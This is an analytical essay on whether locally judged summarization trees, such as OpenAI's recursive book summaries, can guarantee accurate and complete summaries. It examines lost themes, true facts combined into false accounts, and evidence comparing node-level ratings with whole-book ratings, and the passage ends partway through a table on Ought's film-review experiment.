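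Wu and colleagues saw this problem in their own method. They describe a book in which small details imply a buildup of love or resentment. Each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, even though the feeling is a prominent theme of the book. Near the end of *Pride and Prejudice*, Elizabeth asks Darcy how he came to love her, and he can't name a moment: "I was in the middle before I knew that I had begun." His love would still reach the final summary, because he proposes twice and a proposal is a major event, but the same feeling might be lost in a novel whose characters never speak of their feelings.

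Important events can also get lost when they are concentrated in one place. Computer scientists study a similar problem, choosing the best k items from a collection too large for one machine. They split the collection among many machines, each machine passes on at most k′ items, and a final step chooses k from those. *Randomized Composable Core-sets for Distributed Submodular Maximization* (2015) proves that, when the split is unfavorable, no selection rule can guarantee more than on the order of k′/k of the best possible value. The proof puts all the valuable items on one machine, which is like a book where nearly everything happens in one chapter. Suppose the root summary has room for nine events and each chapter summary has room for three. If the nine most important events are all in one chapter, six of them never reach the root. Distributing the items at random raises the limit to the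 order of the square root of k′/k, but a model can't be expected to follow a novel whose passages have been shuffled.

Newer methods have the same structure. *Text summarization via global structure awareness* (2026) describes a system that compresses each segment of a long document independently, joins the results, and then runs a final step to remove repetition and make the whole coherent. That step can use only what the separate compressions kept.

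### What readers of whole books found missing

Labelers in the OpenAI project reported that many summaries missed the "essence" of the story. The model often picked out disconnected, unimportant details instead. The labelers' list of problems, ordered roughly by frequency and severity, places this one right after confusion between characters. One summary of *A Promised Land*, Barack Obama's memoir, never mentioned his presidency. In fantasy and science fiction, the model left out facts about the invented world that a reader needs to follow the plot.

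These omissions may all occur because individual passages take important facts for granted. A passage about an oil spill during Obama's first term takes it for granted that he is president, so a good summary of the passage might not say so. A novel's premise can be left out for the same reason. Suzanne Redfearn's *In an Instant* follows a family after a crash and is narrated by the daughter who died in it. The best human summary starts with this fact, but one of the model's summaries, which labelers gave 2 out of 7 for coverage, never mentions her.

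But these examples can't prove that the tree was at fault. GPT-3 was a weak reader by current standards, and its best summary of *A Promised Land* opens with Obama winning the presidency. The program divided books into chunks partly at random, and Wu and colleagues found that moving the boundaries between chunks changed the summaries significantly. This is better evidence, because what matters in the book doesn't depend on where it is cut, so part of what the model treated as important must have come from the cuts.

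Labelers also found that the model tended to report specific events and rarely judged a character's state of mind or condensed a long chain of events into one development. Its summaries often read like lists of events. An upper node can describe a larger arc only if its child summaries contain enough of it. Wu and colleagues thought that more training at the top of the tree could in theory make the summaries more coherent. That would help if the events that reach the root form an arc, but it would not help with the ten-chapter novel, because no trace of the theme reaches the root.

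### How much detail summaries keep

Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, measured what summaries keep at different levels of detail. They cut 16 recent novels, averaging about 100,000 tokens each, into chunks of about 4,000 tokens. For each chunk, GPT-4o listed key facts at three levels. Root facts state the chunk's central theme, branch facts state supporting ideas or events, and leaf facts give specific details. These names refer to levels of detail within a chunk, not to nodes of a summarization tree.

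GPT-4o also wrote two questions for each chunk, one about its meaning and one about its plot, for a total of 814. Six models each received a whole novel and one question at a time, and wrote a summary to answer the question. GPT-4o then checked which key facts each summary contained. The table shows the average share of key facts the summaries included, with the range across models and positions in the book.

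| Level of detail | Questions about meaning | Questions about plot |
|---|---|---|
| Root (theme of the chunk) | 0.85 (0.76–0.90) | 0.87 (0.77–0.95) |
| Branch (supporting idea or event) | 0.50 (0.43–0.54) | 0.52 (0.43–0.64) |
| Leaf (specific detail) | 0.17 (0.11–0.27) | 0.25 (0.15–0.38) |

The models' recall was up to 0.10 lower for details from the middle of a book than for details from its beginning or end. Longer summaries didn't have noticeably higher recall.

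A summary should leave out most details, so the low figures in the last row aren't necessarily a fault. But the traces of a scattered theme are also details. Suppose chapter summaries keep each trace with a probability of 0.2, independently of the others. On average, two of the ten traces in the example reach the root, with a combined weight of 4. The theme outweighs the largest single event only if at least three traces reach the root, which happens about a third of the time.

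The study provides less evidence about themes that run through a whole book, because its highest level is the theme of one chunk. It also used models that are now out of date, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, and current models probably recall more.

In *Attention Flows*, Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a book get into its summary. They collected Wikipedia plot summaries of 150 novels, had nine models summarize the same books, and used another model to match each summary sentence to the chapters it described. The human summaries skipped 22% of chapters on average, GPT 5.4 skipped 17%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro skipped 24%. The other seven models skipped between 29% and 45%. The models' averages include summaries written from the title alone, which skipped more chapters.

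Labelers in the OpenAI project had found that the model focused more on earlier material, but Hicke and colleagues found that most of their models gave endings more weight than human writers did, especially when the models had the full text. So a model can misjudge what matters in a book even without a tree. A summary can also mention most of the chapters and still leave out what connects them.

### Why a missing theme is harder to see than a false claim

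A judge can check a false statement in a summary by looking for support in the input. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) point out in *COVERAGE-TRACE* that missing information leaves no part of the summary to inspect. To find an omission, the judge first has to work out what the summary should contain.

AI judges have difficulty noticing omissions. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which lines were missing. Three models that found inserted lines in poems almost perfectly were far worse at finding removed ones. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised their scores considerably. A summary has no such marks, and its wording differs from the source throughout.

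Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI judges on pairs of clinical notes that differed by a single error. When the error was an added or altered statement, eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling the flawed note from the sound one, where 0.5 is chance. When the error was an omission, they scored between 0.50 and 0.63. Listing the facts in the consultation first and then looking for each one in the note worked better. The best version flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones.

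Human judges may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions and factual errors at similar rates, roughly a quarter to a third of each. That study used a different task, so the comparison is loose.

A judge who is good at spotting omissions still needs to know which ones matter. Karkehabadi and colleagues test whether a summary depends on one chosen fact, and leave the choice of fact to the user. Lin and Welch (2026), in *OmitEHR*, trained their omission detector on clinicians' past summaries so it could learn which sentences in a patient's record clinicians consider important. When Fox and colleagues had two leading models grade the importance of the same details without a written rubric, the models agreed barely more often than chance.

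A judge in a summarization tree doesn't have the text it needs to decide what matters to the whole book. Suppose the judge at a chapter node checks the summary for every fact in the chapter. It notices that a cold glance is missing and correctly decides that three events in the chapter mattered more. If the book's theme depends on such details, the theme is then missing from the root's input as well as its summary, so comparing the two can't reveal the loss. The judge at a leaf can reject a summary that names the wrong thief because the leaf's text contains the evidence, but no judge in the tree has the evidence to reject the loss of the theme.

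Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, reach a similar conclusion about answer keys written by language models. A reviewer can challenge a wrong entry, but can find a missing one only by redoing the work of writing the key. They argue that no local review can certify that the key is complete. In their tests, models caught planted wrong entries six to seven times as often as planted omissions, though the models answered without reasoning first.

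### What would bring the theme back

The simplest fix is to make the chapter summaries longer. If each chapter summary in the example has room for four items, it will include the chapter's trace of the theme. A judge at the root who adds up the ten traces will then expect the theme in the final summary. But each chapter contains only four items, so the chapter nodes no longer summarize anything.

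A rarer theme needs even more room. Suppose the novel has 100 chapters, a trace of the theme appears in one chapter out of every ten, and each node at the next level covers ten chapters. Each of these nodes receives 30 events and one trace. Because the trace has the lowest weight, a node is sure to keep it only if there is room for all 31 items. Longer summaries also give the judges more to read.

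Another option is to postpone the compression. Morrissey (2026), in *ReadingMachine*, describes a system that extracts short claims from every chunk and groups similar ones before summarizing them. It also tracks "orphans", claims that no summary has picked up, so it can reinsert them. Ten signs of resentment would be easier to notice in one group than in ten separate chapters. Morrissey demonstrated the system once, on 152 documents about industrial policy, and it extracted more than 17,500 claims. Some orphans remained, and Morrissey did not compare the system with an ordinary tree. The user also has to supply research questions, which determine what the system extracts.

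An overseer could give such a question to every node in a tree. If each chapter node must report any sign of how the heroine feels about her husband, its summary will include the trace instead of the event of weight 3. The root then receives ten traces and twenty events, and can produce the ideal summary, worth 30. Leaving out the events of weight 3 doesn't make the final summary worse, since the root would have dropped them anyway.

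To answer questions about books and film scripts, Wu and colleagues reran the tree for each question and included the question at every node. The final summaries correctly answered 29 of 100 sampled questions, compared with 10 when the question was left out. But someone has to think of the question first. An overseer could use a standard list of questions, such as how each main relationship changes, but each question takes up space in the summary, and the list won't cover a theme that nobody expected.

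A second pass could take its questions from the first root summary. This would help with the murder mystery. If the first pass identifies Dr. Marsh as Vane's killer, the second can have every leaf summary keep any detail relevant to his alibi, including the slow clock. But in the ten-chapter novel, the first root summary contains only three events. Questions based on those events wouldn't cover resentment, so the chapter summaries would omit the theme again.

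The second pass has to go back to the text to find the theme. *ReadingMachine* includes a pass over each whole document, or as much of it as the model can take in, to look for points that become visible only when several parts are read together. *LongSumEval* (2026) has a model revise its summary using the source document and a list of important questions the summary left unanswered. Either method could recover the theme, but a judge at the root with only the child summaries would have to reject the addition as unsupported.

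The last repair changes how the task is split. In a *learned decomposition*, the model chooses the subtasks, whereas the OpenAI program followed a fixed rule. In the general procedure that Wu and colleagues sketch, the model chooses subtasks one at a time, so each can depend on earlier answers. The first subtask could be to identify the main characters, and later ones could be to describe how the relationship between each pair develops. The answer for the married couple would draw on all ten traces, so the theme would reach the root with its full importance.

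Wu and colleagues doubted that learned decomposition would solve the problem of scattered details. A question about a relationship covers the whole book, so the model would have to split the work by chapter again, but each chapter node would now have a question about that relationship. Learned decomposition therefore works like giving every node a question, except that the model has to generate the question.

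Some systems get their starting point from elsewhere. *DTCRS* (2026) builds its tree around a user's question, which it breaks into smaller ones using a table of contents. A prompt in *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (2026) tells the model to look through the whole document for its main thesis before dividing it into parts. A current model could do this with a novel and might well detect the resentment. The judges would then have to assess the choice of subtasks as well as the answers. If no subtask covers the marriage, every answer can still be correct and complete, and a judge who hasn't read the book can't tell that a subtask is missing.

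## Accurate statements that combine into a false account

A summary can consist entirely of true statements and still give a false account of a book, because readers infer more than the individual statements. They assume that events happened in roughly the order given, that a name keeps referring to the same person, and that nothing left out would change their view of the rest. When one of these assumptions is wrong, someone who checks each statement separately finds no error.

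According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, these methods are limited because a claim can follow strictly from the evidence and still mislead when readers infer more than the evidence supports. Splitting a text into separate claims may preserve the truth of each one and still lose what they implied together.

The proof for accuracy requires support for every claim in a summary. If we count only stated claims, a tree can pass every check and still mislead its readers. The proof also holds when we include implied claims, but labelers then have to notice claims that no sentence states.

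### True events in a false order

Suppose Mike hits Amy, they break up, and she later goes to the movies with John. A summary says that Amy went to the movies with John, Mike hit her, and they broke up. All three events happened, but a reader will probably conclude that Mike was jealous of John.

The example comes from *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025), which introduces MontageLie, a benchmark built from such rearrangements. Each of its 1,303 items has a source text, a correct short version, and four false versions that range from easy to extreme in difficulty. The sources average about 4,200 words and come from BookSum, a collection of literary texts, and SummScreen, a collection of TV transcripts. Language models wrote the false versions by rearranging the events without adding, removing or altering any. Annotators checked 200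 of these and found the events intact in nearly all.

Zheng and colleagues measured how well automatic judges separate the correct texts from the false ones, using a statistic called AUC-ROC. AUC-ROC is the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen correct text higher than a randomly chosen false one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect judge gets 100% and a judge that guesses gets 50%.

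One of the judges was FActScore, a widely used method that breaks a text into statements of one fact each and checks them separately. With GPT-4o-mini doing the checking, it got 50.5%, almost exactly chance. The same model got 64.2% when it judged each text as a whole, the best result of any existing method. It scored 68.8% on the easy versions and 58.6% on the extreme ones. The judges gave similar scores to correct texts and to paraphrases that told the same events through a different narrative structure, so unusual storytelling wasn't the difficulty.

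Zheng and colleagues then designed a method that checks facts separately but also checks their order. DoveScore sorts the facts in a text into events and descriptions, verifies each one, and compares the order of the verified events in the text with their order in the source. The formula is

DoveScore = α × E × O + (1 − α) × D

where α is the share of facts that are events, E is the share of events that are correct, O is the score for order, and D is the share of descriptions that are correct. The false version of Amy's story also mentions that she is beautiful, so it has three events and one description, all true. FActScore would give it full marks. Of the three possible pairs of events, only one is in the right order (Mike hits Amy before they break up), so O is 1/3. DoveScore is therefore 0.75 × 1 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1, or 0.5.

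DoveScore got 65.3% on the whole benchmark, 14.8 points better than FActScore but only one point better than GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text. On the extreme versions, it did slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini. The order check seems to recover little more than what was lost by splitting the text.

GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2025, but stronger models have had trouble with order too. In the *LongNovel* benchmark, GPT-5.2 identified 82.8% of the wrong numbers in summaries of novels but only 36.3% of the errors in the order of events. False causes were also among the hardest errors for every model tested. The two people who validated the labels agreed less about order than about numbers, though they still agreed well. Models newer than GPT-5.2 may do better.

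A judge can also assess order separately. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, grade answers with a checklist. For a process, the checklist covers whether each step is present and has a separate item for whether the required steps are in sequence. An overseer could give labelers a separate item for order too.

Statements in the correct order can still imply a false cause. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the second doesn't cause the first. *When Verification Fails* (2026) generates test claims on the same principle by prompting a model to keep all observations unchanged and corrupt only how they are combined.

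None of these researchers tested a summarization tree, but local judging should make this kind of error easier to catch than whole-book judging does, provided that labelers read the output as a story and don't just check each sentence separately. The program joins child summaries in book order, so if the model reverses two events while writing a parent summary, the labeler can see both in their original order. The input is also short; at height 1 in the OpenAI project, it was less than a third as long as the average source in MontageLie.

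The labeler has no such advantage when the joined summaries suggest a false order. Darcy's letter in *Pride and Prejudice* describes Wickham's attempt to elope with Darcy's sister Georgiana, which took place before the novel begins. Suppose the leaf summary reads "Wickham tries to elope with Georgiana, but Darcy prevents it." This is accurate but omits the date. At a higher node, this summary comes after one in which Wickham charms Elizabeth, and the model may write that he loses interest in Elizabeth and pursues Georgiana instead. The labeler there sees the two events in that order and has no reason to object. The labeler at the leaf could see the date but had little reason to insist on it, since the passage makes sense without it.

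### Two people under one name

Wikipedia has pages for two men named Dick Hanley, a swimmer born in 1936 and a figure in American football who died in 1970. When Chiang and Lee asked Llama 2 13B for a biography of Dick Hanley, it described one man who was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia supports both dates, so the biography got a FActScore of 100%, although no such man existed.

The biography was part of a larger experiment. Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share, with 4.6 people per name on average. For each name, a search program retrieved five passages, and language models wrote a biography from them. To score the results, they devised D-FActScore, which works in three steps:

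1. Group the facts in the text according to whom they seem to be about, from the point of view of a reader with no outside knowledge.
2. Match each group to the one real person who fits it best.
3. Check every fact in the group against that person's page alone.

The score is the share of all facts that pass. A reader would put every fact in the Dick Hanley biography in one group, and neither man's page supports both dates.

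Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models. Llama 2 13B dropped from 94.8% on FActScore to 78.4% on D-FActScore, Tulu 2 from 91.9% to 83.2%, and ChatGPT from 98.3% to 92.1%. Llama's biographies each read as if they described one person, but they drew on 1.7 people on average. D-FActScore also reversed the order of Llama and Tulu. Llama was better at copying sentences from the passages, which raised its FActScore, but worse at distinguishing between people.

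These models are now old, and later work has improved both the checking and our understanding of what models can do. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), the checker SAFE rewrites each claim to resolve vague references before verifying it, and VeriScore uses neighboring sentences when it extracts claims. In *DnDScore*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze point out a tension between splitting a text, which isolates each fact, and rewriting the facts, which puts context back in. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) found that models' internal representations separate different bearers of the same name fairly well, with AUC scores of 0.8 to 0.9, but that models need the surrounding words to do it. In Llama 2 7B, Georgia the country and Georgia the US state start out mixed together and separate only after several layers.

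Novels add the opposite problem, since one character may have several names. The model behind *Story Ribbons* (2025), a tool that draws diagrams of plots, often failed at first to recognize Jane, Jane Bennet and Miss Bennet as the same person, so the developers added a second model to group the duplicates. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) checks claims against both the relevant scenes and a graph of how the characters are related. It caught an error in GPT-4o-mini's summary of *The Lord of the Rings*, which said the villain Sauron watches the wizard Saruman, when in the script Saruman watches Sauron.

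In the biography experiment, a judge who looked at the model's input could have caught many of the mergers, because the passages kept titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)". A labeler in a tree may not have similar clues.

In *Pride and Prejudice*, "Miss Bennet" means Jane, the eldest daughter, by the custom of the period. But people may also use it for Elizabeth when Jane isn't there, as Darcy's aunt, Lady Catherine, does when she quarrels with Elizabeth in chapter 56. Suppose the leaf summaries refer to characters by title and surname. One from chapter 55 reads "Mr. Bingley proposes to Miss Bennet, and she accepts." The next, from chapter 56, reads "Lady Catherine demands that Miss Bennet promise never to marry Mr. Darcy. Miss Bennet refuses." Both summaries are accurate, but the first is about Jane and the second is about Elizabeth.

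At the parent node, the model writes: "Miss Bennet accepts Mr. Bingley. When Lady Catherine demands that she promise never to marry Mr. Darcy, she refuses." The labeler finds all of this in the input and passes the summary. The next node up may describe a woman who is engaged to one man while hoping to marry his friend. That account merges two separate courtships into a love triangle, even though no labeler has misjudged the text they were given.

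FActScore would give the parent summary 100%, because the book contains a Miss Bennet who accepts Bingley, a demand from Lady Catherine, and a Miss Bennet who refuses it. D-FActScore would treat all three facts as being about one woman. Elizabeth is the best match, but only two of the three facts are true of her, so the score would be 67%.

By a strict standard, the labeler should have rejected the parent summary, because nothing in the input establishes that the two Miss Bennets are the same woman. But that standard would rule out almost any summary that follows a character from one chapter to the next, so labelers have to assume that a repeated name refers to the same person. The proof depends on the same assumption, which is false in this case.

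If the leaf summaries had used "Jane" and "Elizabeth", the labeler could have rejected the same parent summary immediately. So whether a labeler can catch the merger depends on wording that another labeler approved one level down. That labeler had no reason to ask for a first name, because only one Miss Bennet appears in the passage.

An overseer could require full names and give the model a list of characters with the previous context. The model would still have to identify who is speaking, and a 450-word chunk from the middle of a quarrel may not make that clear. If the list confuses two characters, the mistake will spread to every node that uses the list.

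### True sentences that leave a wrong impression

A summary can mislead even when every word in it is copied from the source. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) studied 16 systems that summarize by selecting sentences, or in some cases sentence fragments, and keeping them in their original order. Each system summarized 100 news articles, producing 1,600 summaries in total. Annotators found at least one of five problems in 484 of these, or 30.3%.

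| Problem | What goes wrong | Summaries affected |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect reference | A word such as "he" or "that" refers to something different than in the article | 63 (3.9%) |
| Incomplete reference | Such a word has no clear referent | 247 (15.4%) |
| Incorrect connection | A linking word or fragment attaches to the wrong neighbor | 18 (1.1%) |
| Incomplete connection | A sentence or fragment lacks the neighbor it needs | 171 (10.7%) |
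| Other misleading information | The selection leaves a wrong impression in some other way | 79 (4.9%) |

One article described an expedition to remove trash from Mount Everest and mentioned that more than 200 climbers had died trying to reach the top. A system placed "More than 200 climbers have died" directly before the fragment "to clean up the trash".

The last row of the table shows misleading selection most clearly. One summary in this group gave its two annotators the impression that football players and wrestlers had won a steak-eating contest. Such cases were fairly rare, and at least 405 of the 484 flawed summaries had a problem with reference or connection. But Zhang, Wan and Bansal counted a summary in this row only if both annotators found it misleading. This excluded another 70 summaries that only one annotator found misleading.

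Incomplete references could do more harm in a tree than in a news summary. Zhang, Wan and Bansal give the example source "Jack eats an orange. John eats an apple." The summary "He eats an apple" is true if "he" is John. If the two sentences come from different chunks, the child summaries might be "Jack eats an orange" and "He eats an apple". Once the program joins them, "he" seems to refer to Jack. The parent summary then reports that Jack ate both, and its labeler cannot tell that this is wrong. The leaf's labeler can prevent the error by rejecting a pronoun that has no referent in the summary.

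Current systems mostly write their own sentences, so they can avoid broken connections, but they can still shift the emphasis. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared the tone of summaries with the tone of the interviews and product reviews they summarized. Most of the models changed the framing in 14.5% to 16% of cases, and one small model, Phi-3-mini, did so in 34.5%. With the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) found that models summarizing several articles tend to adopt the vocabulary and line of argument of whichever article comes first. If this also happens with joined child summaries, the opening chapters in each group would influence how the rest are presented.

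Leaving out a single word can make an accurate summary misleading. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for systems that store summaries of past conversations, describes how a system might shorten "I am deathly allergic to peanuts" to "allergic to peanuts". The shorter version is true, but someone relying on it could underestimate the danger.

*Pride and Prejudice* offers a larger example. Elizabeth refuses Darcy's proposal, visits his magnificent estate at Pemberley, and later agrees to marry him. Each statement is true, but together they suggest that she marries him for the house. Elizabeth herself jokes to Jane that she dates her love "from my first seeing his beautiful grounds at Pemberley." The book gives other reasons. Darcy's letter clears him of Wickham's charges, his housekeeper praises his kindness, and he secretly pays Wickham to marry Elizabeth's sister Lydia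 after the two run off together.

If these facts are in the joined child summaries and the model leaves them out, the labeler can see the omission. The output still meets the accuracy criterion because every statement in it has support, so the labeler has to object to the coverage or answer a different question, such as what someone who read only this summary would wrongly believe. If lower nodes have already dropped the facts, even that question won't help, because the input gives the same false impression as the output and the labeler will probably share it. People who judge debates between AI systems face a similar difficulty when a debater misleads them with true statements.

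Recent methods for detecting misleading omissions require material beyond the text under review. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) compares news previews (a headline and an image) with the full context of the story. It trains a fairly small model to detect misleading previews and rewrite their headlines, and this model matches or beats one almost thirty times its size. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) looks for misinformation by reconstructing an article's missing fact from related material. Either approach could work at a leaf, where the passage is available, but not at a higher node.

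A false impression can also become a false statement further up the tree, because accurate statements can mislead the model that writes the next summary. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six models on questions they had answered correctly without help. When the researchers added a statement that was true but didn't apply to the question, the models switched to a particular wrong answer 29.3% of the time. One model accounted for much of this, and the other five averaged 20.6%. False statements that did apply misled the models 75.4% of the time.

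In the Pemberley example, the next summary might state outright that Elizabeth marries Darcy for his estate, and a labeler who accepts likely inferences would pass it.

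## What happened when step judgments were compared with whole-text judgments

Invented examples and scenes from *Pride and Prejudice* can show that local judging may fail, but not how often it does. Measuring that requires comparing the verdicts of people who saw only the parts with those of people who read the whole text. Two projects have done something like this: OpenAI had readers rate finished book summaries, and Ought tested whether people who each saw one step of an argument could tell true claims about a film review from false ones.

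### Forty books, two readers each

Wu and colleagues used the 40 most popular books of 2020 according to Goodreads, a book-review site. GPT-3 had not seen any of them in training. Two labelers read each book, summarized it, and then rated the models' summaries and each other's on the 1-to-7 scale. The labelers agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the models' summaries were better.

Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but most scored lower. The whole-book ratings were also significantly lower than the ratings labelers gave to nodes at any level of the tree. Wu and colleagues did not find this surprising, because the root summary reflects the errors from every level.

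An overseer who had seen only the node ratings would therefore have overestimated the quality of the book summaries. The tree's levels include the root, so the same kind of summary apparently looked better to labelers who had read its inputs than to labelers who had read the book. This is the most direct evidence that local approval overstates quality, but it doesn't show why.

False claims from lower nodes could explain the gap, since only someone who knows the book can spot them at the root. Lost coverage could also explain it. Labelers may also have used the scale differently in the two tasks, so a 4 for a leaf may not mean the same thing as a 4 for a book summary. They rated a leaf after reading a page or two, but when they rated a book summary, they had spent about twelve hours with the book, had written a summary of it, and were also rating another reader's summary.

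Wu and colleagues published five of the model's book summaries with separate ratings for each criterion. They chose the books at random, but required the overall ratings to range from 2 to 6. The table compares these summaries with the best human summary of each book.

| Book | Model, accuracy | Model, coverage | Human, accuracy | Human, coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *In an Instant* | 1.5 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 6.7 |
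| *Transcendent Kingdom* | 4.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| *The Vanishing Half* | 5.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| *Big Summer* | 4.5 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| *Dear Edward* | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| Average | 4.2 | 3.8 | 6.8 | 6.5 |

The model trails by 2.6 points on accuracy and 2.7 on coverage, so neither problem alone seems to explain its lower ratings. The readers were also willing to give a good summary top marks, which is some evidence that they weren't simply harsh. But the sample is tiny, and a reader who dislikes a summary may mark it down on everything. More importantly, there are no published node ratings for these five trees to compare with the book ratings.

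A reader's accuracy rating of 1.5 for the summary of *In an Instant* shows that the summary is wrong about the book, but not which node went wrong or whether the labeler there could have noticed. In the novel, the narrator, Finn, dies in a crash and her friend Mo survives. The model wrote that the crash killed Mo, and two paragraphs later it had Mo watching her mother at a wedding. Labelers reported that the model sometimes gave the protagonist a minor character's name, or even the author's. The error may therefore have started at a leaf where the narrator is only "I", or at a higher node that joined summaries about two girls.

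### Stricter for the whole, or more lenient?

A whole can score lower than its parts because of the scoring rule alone, even if nothing goes wrong between the parts. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, people graded every step of 200 solutions written by AI models, and a solution counted as correct only if all its steps were. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions. Across the three models tested, an average of 58% of steps were right. At that rate, if errors were independent, fewer than one in a hundred nine-step solutions would be free of them. Sonnet 4 got a larger share of its solutions right than that, so the errors must have clustered.

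If readers of a book treated its summary this way, the book ratings would come out lower than the node ratings even if the tree lost nothing. But as described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that people tend to judge a whole summary by its average sentence more than by its worst one. They found the same pattern within single sentences, where people passed some that contained an unsupported detail. A reader who averages could easily be more lenient about a whole summary than a labeler who checks it line by line. So the direction of the bias is unclear, and nobody has measured it for the OpenAI labelers.

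The model's summaries of nonfiction also tended to be rated higher. Six of the 40 books were nonfiction, and their summaries ranked 1st, 2nd, 4th, 5th, 7th and 11th by average rating. Wu and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence. The pattern fits the arguments about context and importance, since a chapter of history usually states its point, while a chapter of a novel may depend on something the reader learns much later. But GPT-3 may also have been better at summarizing nonfiction at every node, which node ratings for the same books would show.

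### Node ratings as a way to compare models

Node ratings were a poor guide to how good a book summary was, but a better guide to which of two models would write the better one. The largest models trained on labelers' comparisons of single nodes wrote significantly better book summaries than those trained only to imitate human-written summaries of nodes. So local judgments did push the model toward something that readers of the whole book valued. (The models trained on comparisons had also learned from much more data, so some of the improvement may be due to that.)

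In two smaller findings, results for single nodes also matched results for whole books. The *temperature* setting controls how random a model's choice of words is, and the temperatures that worked best for single nodes also worked best for whole books. The last large model in the project was worse than the one before it, and the node ratings showed this drop before anyone rated its book summaries.

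That model had become worse at every level of the tree, which makes the effect on the whole summary easy to predict. In another comparison, the best model trained on the full tree did worse at lower nodes and better at higher ones than the best model trained on only a small part of the tree. Readers rated their book summaries about equally. Nobody could have predicted this from the node ratings alone, because they don't show how much a one-point drop at the leaves lowers the rating at the root.

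### Rewarding one node at a time

The training method gives another reason to expect a gap. In reinforcement learning, a model receives rewards for its attempts and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. An *episode* is the stretch of behavior over which the training algorithm adds up rewards. If an episode is a whole game of chess, a sacrifice on move 10 can get credit for a win on move 40.

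In the book project, every node was its own episode, and no reward passed from one node to another. If a leaf summary mentions the slow clock from the murder mystery, and this lets a higher node expose the doctor's alibi, the model gets no credit for that at the leaf. If the clock replaced something that looked more important in the passage, the leaf's reward goes down. The model was therefore trained to get good local ratings, but readers then rated the whole summary, for which it had never received a reward. Some gap between the local and whole-summary ratings would be likely even with perfect labelers.

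Wu and colleagues don't settle whether longer episodes, covering more of the tree, would work better. The model would train on inputs more like the ones it receives in use, but the same amount of compute would cover fewer trees. Judging the whole-book summary would still require someone to read the book, or to trust a model to predict what a reader would say.

The researchers trained the model in three phases. They first used only the opening leaves of each book, then added the first node at height 1, which together with its leaves makes up the *first subtree*, and finally trained on nodes from the full tree. Training on the full tree did not help. Readers rated book summaries from a model trained only on first subtrees, which cover just the opening of each book, about as highly as those from the full-tree model. On the BookSum collection, the first-subtree model's summaries shared slightly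 more wording with the human-written ones than the full-tree model's did.

This result has at least two possible explanations. Summarizing summaries may be the same skill at every height, which would be good for oversight because labelers could teach it at the bottom of the tree, where the inputs are clearest, without labeling the top. Or labels from the top may have been too noisy to teach the model anything. Wu and colleagues had some evidence of noise. The input summaries became worse toward the top of the tree, and labelers agreed with each other less when they found the inputs less coherent. Such noise is a problem for guaranteeing accuracy, because the proof requires exact checks at every height.

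The paper offers two other explanations. The largest models were too expensive to tune properly. The sampling may also have been wrong, because leaves made up only about a third of the training episodes in the last phase but make up nearly nine-tenths of an average tree.

The researchers also doubt their own explanations. Poor sampling could make a model's summaries better higher in the tree and worse at the leaves, but the last model was worse at all heights. It may still have been better at the upper nodes and only looked worse there because it was working from its own poor leaf summaries. Most of the explanations also don't account for why *more* full-tree data would make a model worse. The researchers checked two components that could have deteriorated and found no significant decline on lower nodes. They could not rule out a bug in the training code or chance.

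Each round of training also changes the summaries that a model writes, so the upper nodes then receive inputs unlike those the model trained on. In practice this often helped, and further training on leaves generally raised the ratings at height 1. However, a node's rating still depends partly on the nodes below it. The labeler compares the output only with the input, but a muddled input makes a good output harder to write, so a low rating at height 1 may result from a poor leaf summary.

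### Judging arguments about film reviews one step at a time

Ought's experiment, published in January 2020, used much shorter texts and no AI. An expert used subclaims and short quotations to argue for a claim about a review by the critic Roger Ebert. In some cases the expert was at least 90% confident that the claim was true, and in the rest at least 90% confident that it was false. A second expert, who had also read the review, picked quotations that counted against each step.

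The judges had not read the review, and each judgment covered one step. Some judges saw a subclaim with the quotations for and against it and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim would be if all the subclaims were true. A claim passed only if every step did. The analysis covers 49 of these trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, with 207 steps and 1,552 judgments in total.

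Judges of the same step often disagreed widely, so the result depended on how Ought combined their estimates. For each step, it took the estimate at a chosen percentile and passed the step if that estimate was above a chosen threshold. The table shows four settings of the percentile and threshold. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that judges accepted.

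| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Share of all verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
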